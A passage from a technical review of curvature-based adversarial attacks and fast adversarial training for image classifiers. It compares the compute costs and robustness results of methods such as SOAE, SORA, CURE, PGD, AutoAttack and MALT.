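The finite-difference method needs one gradient evaluation beyond the one at x. A more accurate version takes the gradients at x + hv and x − hv and divides their difference by 2h. It needs two extra evaluations, and its error shrinks with the square of h.

Double backpropagation avoids the choice of h. It computes the input gradient g, takes the dot product g·v, and differentiates that number with respect to the pixels while holding v fixed. The result is exactly Hv, a fact that *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) uses. For example, if the loss is a²b, then g = (2ab, a²). With v = (1, 2), g·v is 2ab + 2a². Its derivatives with respect to a and b are 2b + 4a and 2a, the two entries of Hv.

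The second backward pass runs through the computation that produced g, so the software has to keep a record of that computation. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (2025) warns that this can use a lot of memory, while *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* assumes it needs at most twice the memory of a gradient. *Rod Flow* (2026) describes another exact method, which carries the derivative along v forward through the gradient computation, and estimates that it takes roughly as much work as computing two gradients.

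Other estimates range from one gradient evaluation per Hessian-vector product to about six. *Second-order optimization with lazy Hessians* treats a product as equivalent to one gradient. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at about 12 evaluations of the function, or six gradients if a forward pass takes half as much compute as a gradient. Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues ran the benchmark that measured two to three gradients in JAX for *How to compute Hessian-vector products?* (2024), and they wanted to show that practitioners overestimate the compute required.

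*Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) reports a less favourable measurement in PyTorch, from training a network on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the length of the gradient. The penalty requires a Hessian-vector product at each step. Training took 3 hours 14 minutes with forward differences, 4 hours 27 minutes with central differences and 8 hours 40 minutes with automatic differentiation. Central differences need one more gradient evaluation per product than forward differences. If that accounts for the extra 73 minutes, an automatic product took about as long as 5.5 gradient evaluations, compared with one for a forward difference. Accuracy was nearly the same (94.34% for automatic differentiation and 94.20% for forward differences, in a preliminary setup).

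Those products were with respect to weights, but an attack backpropagates through the same layers, so the ratios should be similar. Both kinds of product also run well on a GPU. One call on a batch returns each image's own Hv, because one image's loss normally doesn't depend on another image's pixels.

### Gradient evaluations per step

The next table lists the gradient evaluations per step for the attacks in the earlier sections. The trust-region row assumes five products at two to three evaluations each. The SOAE row includes one evaluation for g, one for the initial Hg, and one for each product in the solver's loop.

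| Method | CIFAR-10 | 224×224 image |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ACG or AdaMI | 1 | 1 |
| Virtual adversarial training, one power iteration | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| L-BFGS with a line search | 1 per trial step | 1 per trial step |
| Second-order trust region | 11–16 | 11–16 |
| SOAE at its recommended thresholds | 67–119 | 748–1,326 |
| Full Hessian by finite differences | 3,073 | 150,529 |

The SOAE figures use the subspace sizes that Qian and colleagues measured. They also write that the subspace can be as small as one twentieth of the Hessian's dimension. That would require 154 products per step on CIFAR-10, more than seven times the computation of a 20-step PGD run, and about 7,500 per step on ImageNet. The measured sizes are smaller but still large. The paper also states that 15 dimensions are enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but even at the loosest threshold tested, the solver needed 17 for MNIST and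 22 for CIFAR-10.

SOAE needs about three iterations to match PGD. On CIFAR-10, these take 201 to 357 gradient evaluations, 10 to 18 times as many as 20-step PGD. A solver should need at most nine products for a ten-class ReLU network, and if it stopped there, each step would take 11 evaluations. Computing W directly would take about half as many.

### Line searches in a batch

Quasi-Newton steps appear to need little computation in the table, but the count of trial steps leaves out a problem with running them on a GPU. A GPU is efficient because it processes hundreds of images at once, whereas a line search decides separately for each image whether to accept a trial step. When the search rejects a step for one image, the other images have to wait while it tries another step for that image.

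Suppose each trial step passes the Wolfe conditions with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A single image needs 1.1 trials per iteration on average. In a batch of 256, the chance that every image's first trial passes is about 2 in a trillion, and the slowest image needs 3.2 trials on average. If the GPU reprocesses the whole batch for every trial, about two thirds of its work is wasted.

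An attacker could drop the images that have finished, but then the second trial would have about 26 images and the third about 3. A pass over so few images doesn't take proportionally less time, because most of the GPU sits idle. An attacker could also treat the whole batch as one long vector and run a single L-BFGS search on it. This needs only one line search, but every image must use the same step length. It also mixes the images' curvature, since each s·q becomes a sum over all of them.

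First-order attacks avoid the problem because they don't test a step before taking it. PGD uses a fixed step size, and Auto-PGD adjusts each image's step size from losses it has already computed. Yao and colleagues' trust-region attack also skips the test, keeping every step and changing the radius afterwards.

### Inside adversarial training

Adversarial training runs the attack on every training image in every pass through the data. For 30 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, ordinary training takes 1.5 million gradient evaluations. Training on FGSM examples takes 3 million, because each image needs one evaluation for the attack and one for the weight update. Training with ten-step PGD takes 16.5 million. Training with a single SOAE iteration per image would take 102 to 180 million, about 6 to 11 times as many as with PGD.

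An attacker can't save much of this by reusing curvature from earlier passes through the data. The pairs an L-BFGS attack stores are specific to one image and one set of weights, and the weights have changed by the next pass. Keeping ten pairs for every CIFAR-10 training image would also take 12 GB.

FGSM would be the obvious choice on cost, but it often fails through catastrophic overfitting. At some point in training, often within a single pass through the data, accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM rises. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 8/255 and then tested it at other budgets:

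| Test budget | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% |

A change of 3/255 did far more damage than one of 5/255 in the same direction. The network's accuracy under FGSM at 5/255 was also higher than the average of about 84% that such networks reach on unmodified images. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. FGSM always moves the same distance, so the network can lower its training loss by becoming confident only around the points that FGSM reaches. The loss then rises and falls again between the image and the FGSM example, and PGD finds the higher loss in between because it takes smaller steps.

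A loss that rises and then falls along a line has negative curvature there, so even a rough estimate of curvature could help the attacker choose a step length.

### SORA: curvature from a gradient already computed

SORA is a training method that estimates this curvature without any extra passes through the network. Let p = sign(g) be the FGSM direction. The slope of the loss along p at the starting point is p·g, which is the sum of the absolute values of g, written ‖g‖₁. After a step of size α along p, the gradient is g′ and the slope is p·g′. Their ratio is

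v = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

If v is 1, the slope hasn't changed. If v is 0, the step has reached a point where the loss is flat along p.

The slope has fallen by a fraction 1 − v over a distance α. If it keeps falling at the same rate, it reaches zero at

α* = α / (1 − v)

This is a secant step, which applies the idea BFGS uses in many dimensions to a single line. It lands on the peak of the quadratic model along p. If v is 1 or more, the loss isn't curving downwards, so the model has no peak in that direction and SORA uses its largest allowed step.

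In practice, SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant α₀ and caps the result at twice the perturbation budget ε. When v = 0.8, the slope has lost a fifth of its value and the formula gives a step of 5α₀. With α₀ = ε = 8/255, that is 40/255, which the cap reduces to 16/255. The published setting of α₀ = 0.02, about 5.1/255, gives 25.5/255 and also hits the cap. With that setting, the step is shorter than the cap only when v is below 0.68.

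The saving comes from where g′ is computed. Training already runs a backward pass on the adversarial example to get the gradient for the weights, and extending this pass by one layer to the pixels gives g′. Each training step works like this:

1. Add random noise of up to ε to each pixel value, then compute g and p.
2. Draw a separate step size for each pixel value, uniformly between 0 and α*. Move along p by those amounts and clip to the valid pixel range.
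3. Run the backward pass that updates the weights, and keep g′ as well.
4. Compute the new ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁, mix it into a running average v with a weight of 0.05, and use v to set α* for the next batch.

The curvature estimate is therefore a single number, which SORA applies to different images and slightly newer weights. Teymourian and colleagues justify this by arguing that catastrophic overfitting affects all images at once and that the weights change little in one update. The random step sizes average half of α*, so the cap of 2ε gives an average step of ε. SORA doesn't project the result back into the budget, so individual pixels can move by more than ε. The resulting images are acceptable for training but would not be valid attacks at that budget.

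Because α₀ is constant, α* also isn't an exact secant step. If the loss along p were exactly quadratic, with its peak at a distance P, the estimate would settle at √(2α₀P). For any P between α₀/2 and 2α₀, or roughly 2.5/255 to 10/255, the peak would lie between SORA's average step and its largest one. By this rough estimate, some pixels' steps would fall short of the peak and others would go past it.

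### SORA's accuracy and training time

Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with 14 other training methods. The table shows results for a PreActResNet-18 at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs. PathMNIST contains small images of colorectal tissue. N-FGSM starts from stronger random noise than usual and doesn't clip the perturbation to the budget. AAER penalizes adversarial examples that have a lower loss than the original image, and ELLE penalizes departures from a linear loss. The cost column counts gradient evaluations per training image, including the weight update.

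| Training | Cost | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | PathMNIST, no attack | PathMNIST, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 83.80% | 0.00% | 36.54% | 0.42% |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 79.05% | 43.95% | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| AAER | 2 | 79.38% | 43.96% | 81.43% | 1.89% |
| ELLE | 2.5 | 83.74% | 40.63% | 79.80% | 34.60% |
| SORA | 2 | 79.90% | 43.83% | 84.88% | 35.54% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 3 | 83.78% | 42.30% | 83.49% | 40.84% |
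| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 79.37% | 46.15% | 77.62% | 50.70% |

On CIFAR-10, SORA did no better than N-FGSM, which doesn't estimate curvature. The reason is that α* stayed at the cap for nearly all of training, so the curvature estimate had almost no effect. Changing α₀ from 0.01 to 0.05 also made little difference there.

PathMNIST was different, because α* kept changing and the other low-compute methods mostly failed. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the adaptive step size, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random sampling of step sizes changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. This is good evidence that the curvature estimate helps on this dataset.

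The comparison on PathMNIST favours SORA somewhat, since Teymourian and colleagues used that dataset to choose α₀ and the weight of the running average. With the cap at 2ε and the same averaging weight, raising α₀ from 0.02 to 0.05 cut accuracy under PGD from 45.56% to 19.90%. At α₀ = 0.05, the step doesn't shrink until v falls below 0.2, which is probably too late. ELLE with a penalty 16 times as strong reached 44.21% under PGD on PathMNIST, about the same as SORA, but the stronger penalty lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10.

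They also claim that SORA is the only fast method to match or beat the best results in every setting, but their results contradict this. On TinyImageNet with a WideResNet-28, SORA reached 14.31% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM reached 16.58%, though SORA was about six points more accurate on unmodified images. On PathMNIST with a SENet-18, ELLE reached 39.88% and SORA 34.76%. SORA did have the best result on ImageNet-100, with 18.56% against 17.18% for AAER and 15.52% for N-FGSM, but from a single run.

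Teymourian and colleagues report that training with ELLE took twice as long as with SORA and used three times the memory. This gap is larger than the difference in pass counts because those counts don't include the number of images processed in each pass. By pass count, SORA needs the same amount of computation as plain FGSM and two elevenths as much as ten-step PGD.

Two-step PGD is a more demanding comparison because it needs only one more gradient evaluation than SORA. It uses that evaluation to compute a new direction for each image, whereas SORA estimates one step length for a whole batch. Two-step PGD was 5.3 points more robust than SORA on PathMNIST and 1.5 points less robust on CIFAR-10.

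## Why has curvature rarely beaten the gradient on image classifiers?

The extra computation that curvature requires explains only part of its record. FHSM, the one-step attack along H⁻¹g, succeeded on fewer images than FGSM even though it used more gradient evaluations. The trust-region attack gained at most 1.8 percentage points per iteration from H, so H would have helped it little even if computing H took no time. The shape of the loss, the shape of the perturbation budget and the ways gradient attacks fail explain the rest.

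### How linear are networks within the budget?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers deliberately make networks nearly linear because this makes them easier to train. ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear, and researchers tune sigmoid networks so that their units operate mostly in the nearly linear middle of the curve. If the loss is almost linear over the whole perturbation budget, the gradient at the original image gives the attacker nearly all the information needed, and the Hessian adds little.

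*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that one gradient step is usually enough to change the class when the network's weights are random. The network has d inputs with a typical size of 1, and the sign of its single output gives the class. With high probability, the output and the length of its gradient both have a size that doesn't depend on d. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are at most about 1/√d in absolute value, ignoring logarithmic factors. When d is large, the gradient therefore changes little over a step of constant length, and such a step flips the sign. The step is small compared with the input, which has length √d.

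Over a gradient step of length r, the linear term is about r and the quadratic term is at most r²/(2√d). A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, so for a step of length 1 the quadratic term is less than 1% of the linear one.

The same bounds can be used to compare the linear and quadratic terms under an L∞ budget. A sign step changes every input value by ε, so its squared length is ε²d and the quadratic term is at most ½ε²√d. The linear term is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, which is about 0.8ε√d if the gradient has length 1 and its values are normally distributed. The quadratic term is then at most about 0.6ε times the linear one, or 2% at ε = 8/255, regardless of the number of pixels. This estimate leaves out constants that depend on the activation function.

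*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the one-step result to random ReLU networks of any fixed depth, if no layer is too narrow. It also shows that a random network whose depth grows fast enough with the input size computes a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that one small step of a suitable size also works for two-layer networks with other activations.

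All of these networks have random weights, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) gives a partial answer for two-layer networks whose training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. It proves that, in directions perpendicular to the data, the gradient changes little between an image and a nearby adversarial example. But the proof relies on the first-layer weights keeping their random initial values in those directions throughout training.

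Melamed and colleagues also measured linearity in large trained networks, using the size of the change in the gradient between x and x + v, divided by the size of the gradient at x. By a lemma of Bubeck and colleagues, if this ratio never exceeds α along a gradient step, the linear approximation predicts the change in the output to within a fraction α. Melamed and colleagues took 100 small steps to the edge of the perturbation budget, which was 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The ratio stayed very small along random directions but grew larger along the gradient, because small deviations accumulated.

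The average ratio was nearly the same on both datasets, although ImageNet images have almost 50 times as many values. Melamed and colleagues take this as evidence that near-linearity holds in high dimensions, but the ImageNet budget was half as large, which should itself have lowered the ratio. Both networks had also been adversarially trained, which changes the result considerably.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 before and after fine-tuning it on DeepFool examples. The table gives the network's accuracy under attack with an L∞ budget of 4/255.

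| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

For the ordinary network, one gradient step left 38.0% accuracy and seven steps left 0.5%, so the gradient at the original image was a poor guide to the edge of the perturbation budget. The linear explanation therefore fails for this network, but a second-order attack still has almost nothing to gain, because PGD fools nearly every image with seven gradient evaluations, fewer than the second-order trust-region attack needs for one step. For the fine-tuned network, one gradient step did almost as well as twenty.

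The cross-entropy loss can have large curvature even where the logits are nearly linear. For example, if a two-class ReLU network is exactly linear between an image with a margin of 5 and the decision boundary, the linear model of the loss predicts 0.04 at the boundary and the quadratic model predicts 0.12, but the true value is 0.69. This curvature doesn't help the attacker choose a direction, because the loss depends on the image only through the margin. The direction that lowers the margin fastest is therefore the best one under both models and the true loss.

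### Signs at the corners of the budget

The quadratic model of a ReLU network's cross-entropy is convex, and a convex function always has a maximum over a box at one of the box's corners. At a corner, every pixel has moved up or down as far as the budget and the valid pixel range allow. An L∞ attacker using this model therefore only has to choose a sign for each pixel.

Newton's method is fast largely because it adjusts how far it moves in each direction. In a long narrow valley, it might move ten units along the floor and one unit across it. At a corner of the allowed perturbation region, the budget has already fixed the distance along each coordinate, so the method loses much of this advantage.

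The Hessian H can still change which corner is best. A pixel is on the wrong side if its entry in the gradient at the corner, g + Hd, has the opposite sign from its entry in g. This happens mostly to pixels with small gradients, which matter least. As a rough guide, suppose the gradient values follow a bell curve and the step adds a random change to each, with a fifth of their spread. About 6% of the signs flip, but an attacker who keeps the old signs loses only about 2% of the slope available at the new point.

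PGD corrects wrong signs in the perturbation by recomputing the gradient, and it can do that ten times with less computation than one second-order trust-region step. Even with the exact Hessian, finding the best corner of the L∞ ball for a general quadratic is NP-hard.

The experiments fit the corner-geometry explanation fairly well. PyGRANSO, which uses BFGS, came closest to Auto-PGD under L2 budgets and fell furthest behind under L∞. ACG made nearly all of its gain over Auto-PGD while its steps were long enough to move a pixel from one end of its range to the other. But corner geometry can't be the whole explanation, because L2HESS was weaker than a plain gradient step even under L2 budgets, which have no corners.

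### Attacks that lose the gradient

Gradient attacks that fail badly often do so because of the loss function or an uninformative derivative. The Hessian comes from the same network and loss, so it usually fails too.

The clearest case where curvature doesn't help is a saturated softmax. The gradient and the Hessian both shrink as the network grows more confident, and once both round to zero, the Newton step becomes zero divided by zero. Defensive distillation stopped L-BFGS this way, and Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by changing the loss while keeping the optimizer.

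A defence that rounds pixel values deprives an attack of both useful gradients and useful curvature, because the slope and second derivative of rounding are zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy is to treat the rounding layer as if it had a slope of 1 during the backward pass, without changing the optimizer.

Defences that add random noise inside the network disrupt second-order attacks more than they disrupt PGD. If each gradient has an independent error of size s, the difference between two gradients has an error of about 1.4s. The finite-difference method divides this difference by the step size h, so with h = 0.01 the error grows to about 140s.

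Attackers can also aim at the wrong class. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only the nine wrong classes with the largest logits, because each target takes a separate run. Melamed and colleagues instead rank up to 100 classes by the score

(true logit − rival logit) / ‖gradient of that difference‖

One attack uses DeepFool's linear estimate of the distance to each class boundary, computed once at the original image, to pick the nine closest classes, and then runs Auto-PGD against each of them. On two ImageNet images that AutoAttack failed to fool, the target classes that worked had the 18th and 52nd largest logits. Choosing targets this way uses no curvature, and its success is some evidence that the linear estimate holds over the whole perturbation budget.

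### The gradient and the direction of greatest curvature

Curvature can improve an attack's direction only if the Hessian H turns the step away from the gradient g. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine between g and the top eigenvector of H on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It averaged 0.43 for the ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

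They estimated H from gradients a finite distance apart. For a ReLU network, this captures changes in slope between linear regions that the exact second derivative misses. The formula for the cross-entropy Hessian also predicts some alignment between the gradient g and the direction of greatest curvature, because H is nearly a multiple of ggᵀ when one rival class has most of the remaining probability.

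Their theorem shows how much this alignment limits a second-order attack. Let u be the top eigenvector, ν > 0 its eigenvalue, and c the amount by which the loss must rise to change the label. Under the quadratic model, the smallest L2 change r* satisfies

(‖g‖/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1)

The lower bound is the distance needed if g and u pointed the same way, so that direction had both the full slope and the full curvature. The upper bound is the distance needed along u. The two bounds are equal when g and u are parallel.

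With ‖g‖, ν and c all set to 1, the lower bound on the size of the change is 0.73. If there is no curvature in directions other than u, an attacker who moves straight along g needs a change of 0.76 when the cosine between g and u is 0.90, and 0.92 when it is 0.43. A perfect second-order attack could therefore shorten the change by at most 4% on a network like the fine-tuned one and at most 21% on one like the ordinary network. These figures are for a single step, and an attack that recomputes the gradient as it moves would recover part of the difference.

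### Training that flattens the loss

A stronger optimizer would be most useful against the networks that are hardest to attack, but those networks also have the least curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed all 3,072 eigenvalues of H at 100 test images and found that adversarial fine-tuning had made them much smaller. Even in the ordinary network, only a few eigenvalues were large.

They tested whether low curvature causes robustness by training networks to have low curvature. Their method, CURE, penalizes the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian vectors z. A finite difference replaces Hz, so the penalty becomes the squared change in the gradient over a short step. To save computation, CURE applies the penalty only along directions likely to have high curvature. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, with attacks by 20-step PGD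 at 8/255.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no attack | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, no attack | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE scores 4 to 7 points below adversarial training, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the two as on par. But CURE raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 36% or more without training on adversarial examples, so reducing curvature appears to help.

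This result is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to linearity, because the two claims concern different parts of the loss. A steep slope added up over thousands of pixels is enough to create an adversarial example, and upward curvature brings that example closer to the original image. Flattening the curvature therefore moves adversarial examples farther away but leaves the effect of the slope in place.

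Low measured curvature doesn't prove that a network is robust. *Adversarial Robustness through Regularization* (2020) introduced SOAR, a regularizer that penalizes an upper bound on the highest loss that the quadratic model allows within the budget. Qian and colleagues tested a SOAR-trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and found that it kept 57.92% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 20.41% under AutoAttack. They note that SOAR's developers had also reported this weakness, and suggest that the method overfits to a particular loss function.

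The cross-entropy formulas suggest how that could happen. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 leaves the decision boundaries in place but, for a confidently classified image, shrinks both g and H towards zero. Training can therefore reduce a penalty on the slope and curvature of the cross-entropy without moving any adversarial example further away. It is uncertain whether this happened in SOAR's networks, but the gap between the two attacks shows that PGD had seriously overestimated their robustness.

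The loss surface can also stop being flat partway through adversarial training. Teymourian and colleagues track the cosine between the gradients at the start and end of an FGSM step. For a short step of size α along v, one minus this cosine is about α²/2 times the squared length of the part of Hv/‖g‖ perpendicular to g, so curvature that only changes the length of g doesn't affect it. In one FGSM training run, the cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD and FGSM visibly separated. Once the cosine has fallen, the network is one of the few where an attacker who uses a single gradient step would gain a lot from curvature.

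### Is PGD a universal first-order adversary?

Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached similar losses from 100,000 random starts. They conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, so a network that resists it should resist any attack that relies on input gradients.

The conjecture is less informative about second-order attacks than it may seem. It classifies attacks by the information they use, and a finite-difference Hessian-vector product is computed from the difference between two input gradients. Taken literally, the conjecture therefore covers SOAE as well as L-BFGS. An attack that uses exact Hessian-vector products falls outside the definition, but gradients can approximate those products as closely as rounding allows. In practice, attacks that use curvature differ from those that don't in how they use their gradient evaluations.

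The restart experiments also concern the height of the loss, so they don't show whether a method that uses curvature could reach the same height in fewer steps. Curvature wouldn't help find the rare, much higher peak that the restarts couldn't rule out, because H describes the loss only near the current image.

Later results support a weaker version of the conjecture. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points more than 20-step PGD on the PGD-trained ResNet18 that Qian and colleagues tested, but the difference was more than 36 points on the SOAR network of the same size. Plain PGD with one loss is therefore not universal, although stronger attacks built from the same gradients have usually been enough to show when it overestimates robustness.

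### AutoAttack, RobustBench and AttackBench

RobustBench, the standard public benchmark for defended networks, measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn. Melamed and colleagues counted the passes AutoAttack needs for an image that survives all four.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 100 | 100 |
| Auto-PGD against nine target classes | 900 | 900 |
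| FAB against nine target classes | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 7,827 | 1,900 |

None of the four attacks in AutoAttack computes a Hessian-vector product or keeps a quasi-Newton matrix. Together they take about as much compute as 4,900 gradient evaluations, assuming a forward pass takes half as much as a gradient evaluation. The targeted Auto-PGD runs use a logit margin divided by the spread of the largest logits, so multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the loss. Square Attack needs no gradients, which protects the test against defences that hide them.

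MALT, the attack with the better choice of targets, needs the equivalent of about 950 gradient evaluations. Melamed and colleagues tested it on nine defended networks from RobustBench. It succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, plus up to seven more out of 10,000 on CIFAR-100 and one to three more out of 5,000 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 they kept the best of five runs, which favours MALT slightly. On ImageNet, MALT was about five times faster than AutoAttack.

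When Melamed and colleagues used FAB in place of Auto-PGD on the best ImageNet network, robust accuracy rose from 59.84% to 60.64%. Ranking all 1,000 classes instead of 100 made no difference. A new optimizer therefore seems unlikely to lower robust accuracy much on such networks, unless all of these attacks miss the same adversarial examples.

*Less is more* finds that shorter sequences of AutoAttack's components often match the full set with much less compute, and that the benefit of random starts depends on the network's architecture. AutoAttack was still a standard test in 2026, when Teymourian and colleagues used it to compare SORA with other training methods.

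AttackBench, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares gradient-based attacks, whereas RobustBench mainly compares defences. It gives every attack the same limit on forward and backward passes, then scores it by how close its perturbations come to the smallest ones found by any attack. Out of more than 100 implementations, only a few did better than the rest, and some had faults that kept them from finding better solutions. Such faults may explain why two of the older comparisons disagreed so widely about DeepFool on the same CIFAR-10 architecture.

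### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of curvature would give the first-order and second-order attacks the same number of gradient evaluations per image, counting Hessian-vector products and line-search trial steps. Both attacks would use the same loss and target classes, and the researchers would tune the first-order attack as carefully as the new one. The first-order attack could also use its spare evaluations for restarts. With 1,000 evaluations, for example, Auto-PGD can make ten runs of 100 steps, while a second-order attack with five Hessian-vector products per step gets 60 to 90 steps in all.

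Papers often leave the budget unclear. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) presents an attack that uses gradients to follow the decision boundary, and one reviewer called its like-for-like comparison "a bit convoluted" in the published reviews.

The next table applies these conditions to the attacks from the earlier sections.

| Attack and baseline | Same gradient evaluations? | Same loss? | Result |
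|---|---|---|---|
| FHSM against FGSM | No, FHSM used more | Yes | Behind |
| Trust region with and without H | No, about 11–16 to 1 per step | Yes | Slightly ahead |
| SOAE against 20-step PGD | No, SOAE used far more | Not clear | Ahead |
| SOAE against AutoAttack | No, SOAE probably used fewer on CIFAR-10 | No | Mixed |
| LP-BFGS against Adam | No, line search uncounted | Yes, in one version | Mostly behind |
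| PyGRANSO against Auto-PGD | No, about ten times slower | Yes | Level under L2, behind under L∞ |
| ACG against Auto-PGD | Yes | Yes | Ahead on 63 of 64 networks |

Only ACG meets all the conditions, and its advantage came mainly from moving between target classes. FHSM and LP-BFGS mostly did worse than gradient methods despite using extra compute, so a stricter test would make their results worse.

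SOAE's claim against AutoAttack deserves more attention than its claim against PGD. Four SOAE iterations on CIFAR-10 take about 270 to 480 gradient evaluations, far fewer than AutoAttack can use, so unequal compute doesn't explain SOAE's lead on some networks. The lead was more than 8 points on a PGD-trained ImageNet-100 network. MALT's largest improvement over AutoAttack was 0.07 points, although on different networks and with different budgets.

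A gap that large would mean that the standard evaluation badly overstates the robustness of ordinary adversarially trained networks. An error in one of the two setups is at least as likely, given the other inconsistencies in the SOAE results. *Developing Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a journal article, returns to the method, but it has the same lead author as the earlier paper. An independent group could settle the question by running SOAE on a few RobustBench networks, which already have public AutoAttack results.

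### Where curvature does help

Smooth activations make the logits curve, so the Hessian contains information that a ReLU network's Hessian lacks. Even then, using curvature has made attacks only slightly stronger. Curvature bounds have been more useful for certificates, where Singla and Feizi used them to prove that some perturbations were the smallest possible.

The case for using the Hessian is stronger in virtual adversarial training, because the gradient of its loss is exactly zero at the original image, though PGD can also avoid that point by starting from a random perturbation.

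PyGRANSO did well on perceptual distances, which have no simple projection for PGD to use. Much of its success probably comes from how it handles constraints, but Liang and colleagues didn't test the same solver without its BFGS matrix.

Melamed and colleagues suggest that a second-order approximation could also help choose target classes. Suppose two candidate classes have margins of 3 and 3.2, and both margins fall by 1 per unit of distance. The linear score picks the first class, at a distance of 3. If the second margin has a curvature of −0.2 along its own direction and the first has none, the second class is closer, with its boundary only 2.55 away. Estimating this curvature takes about one extra gradient evaluation per candidate class, so checking 100 classes would add about a tenth to MALT's compute.
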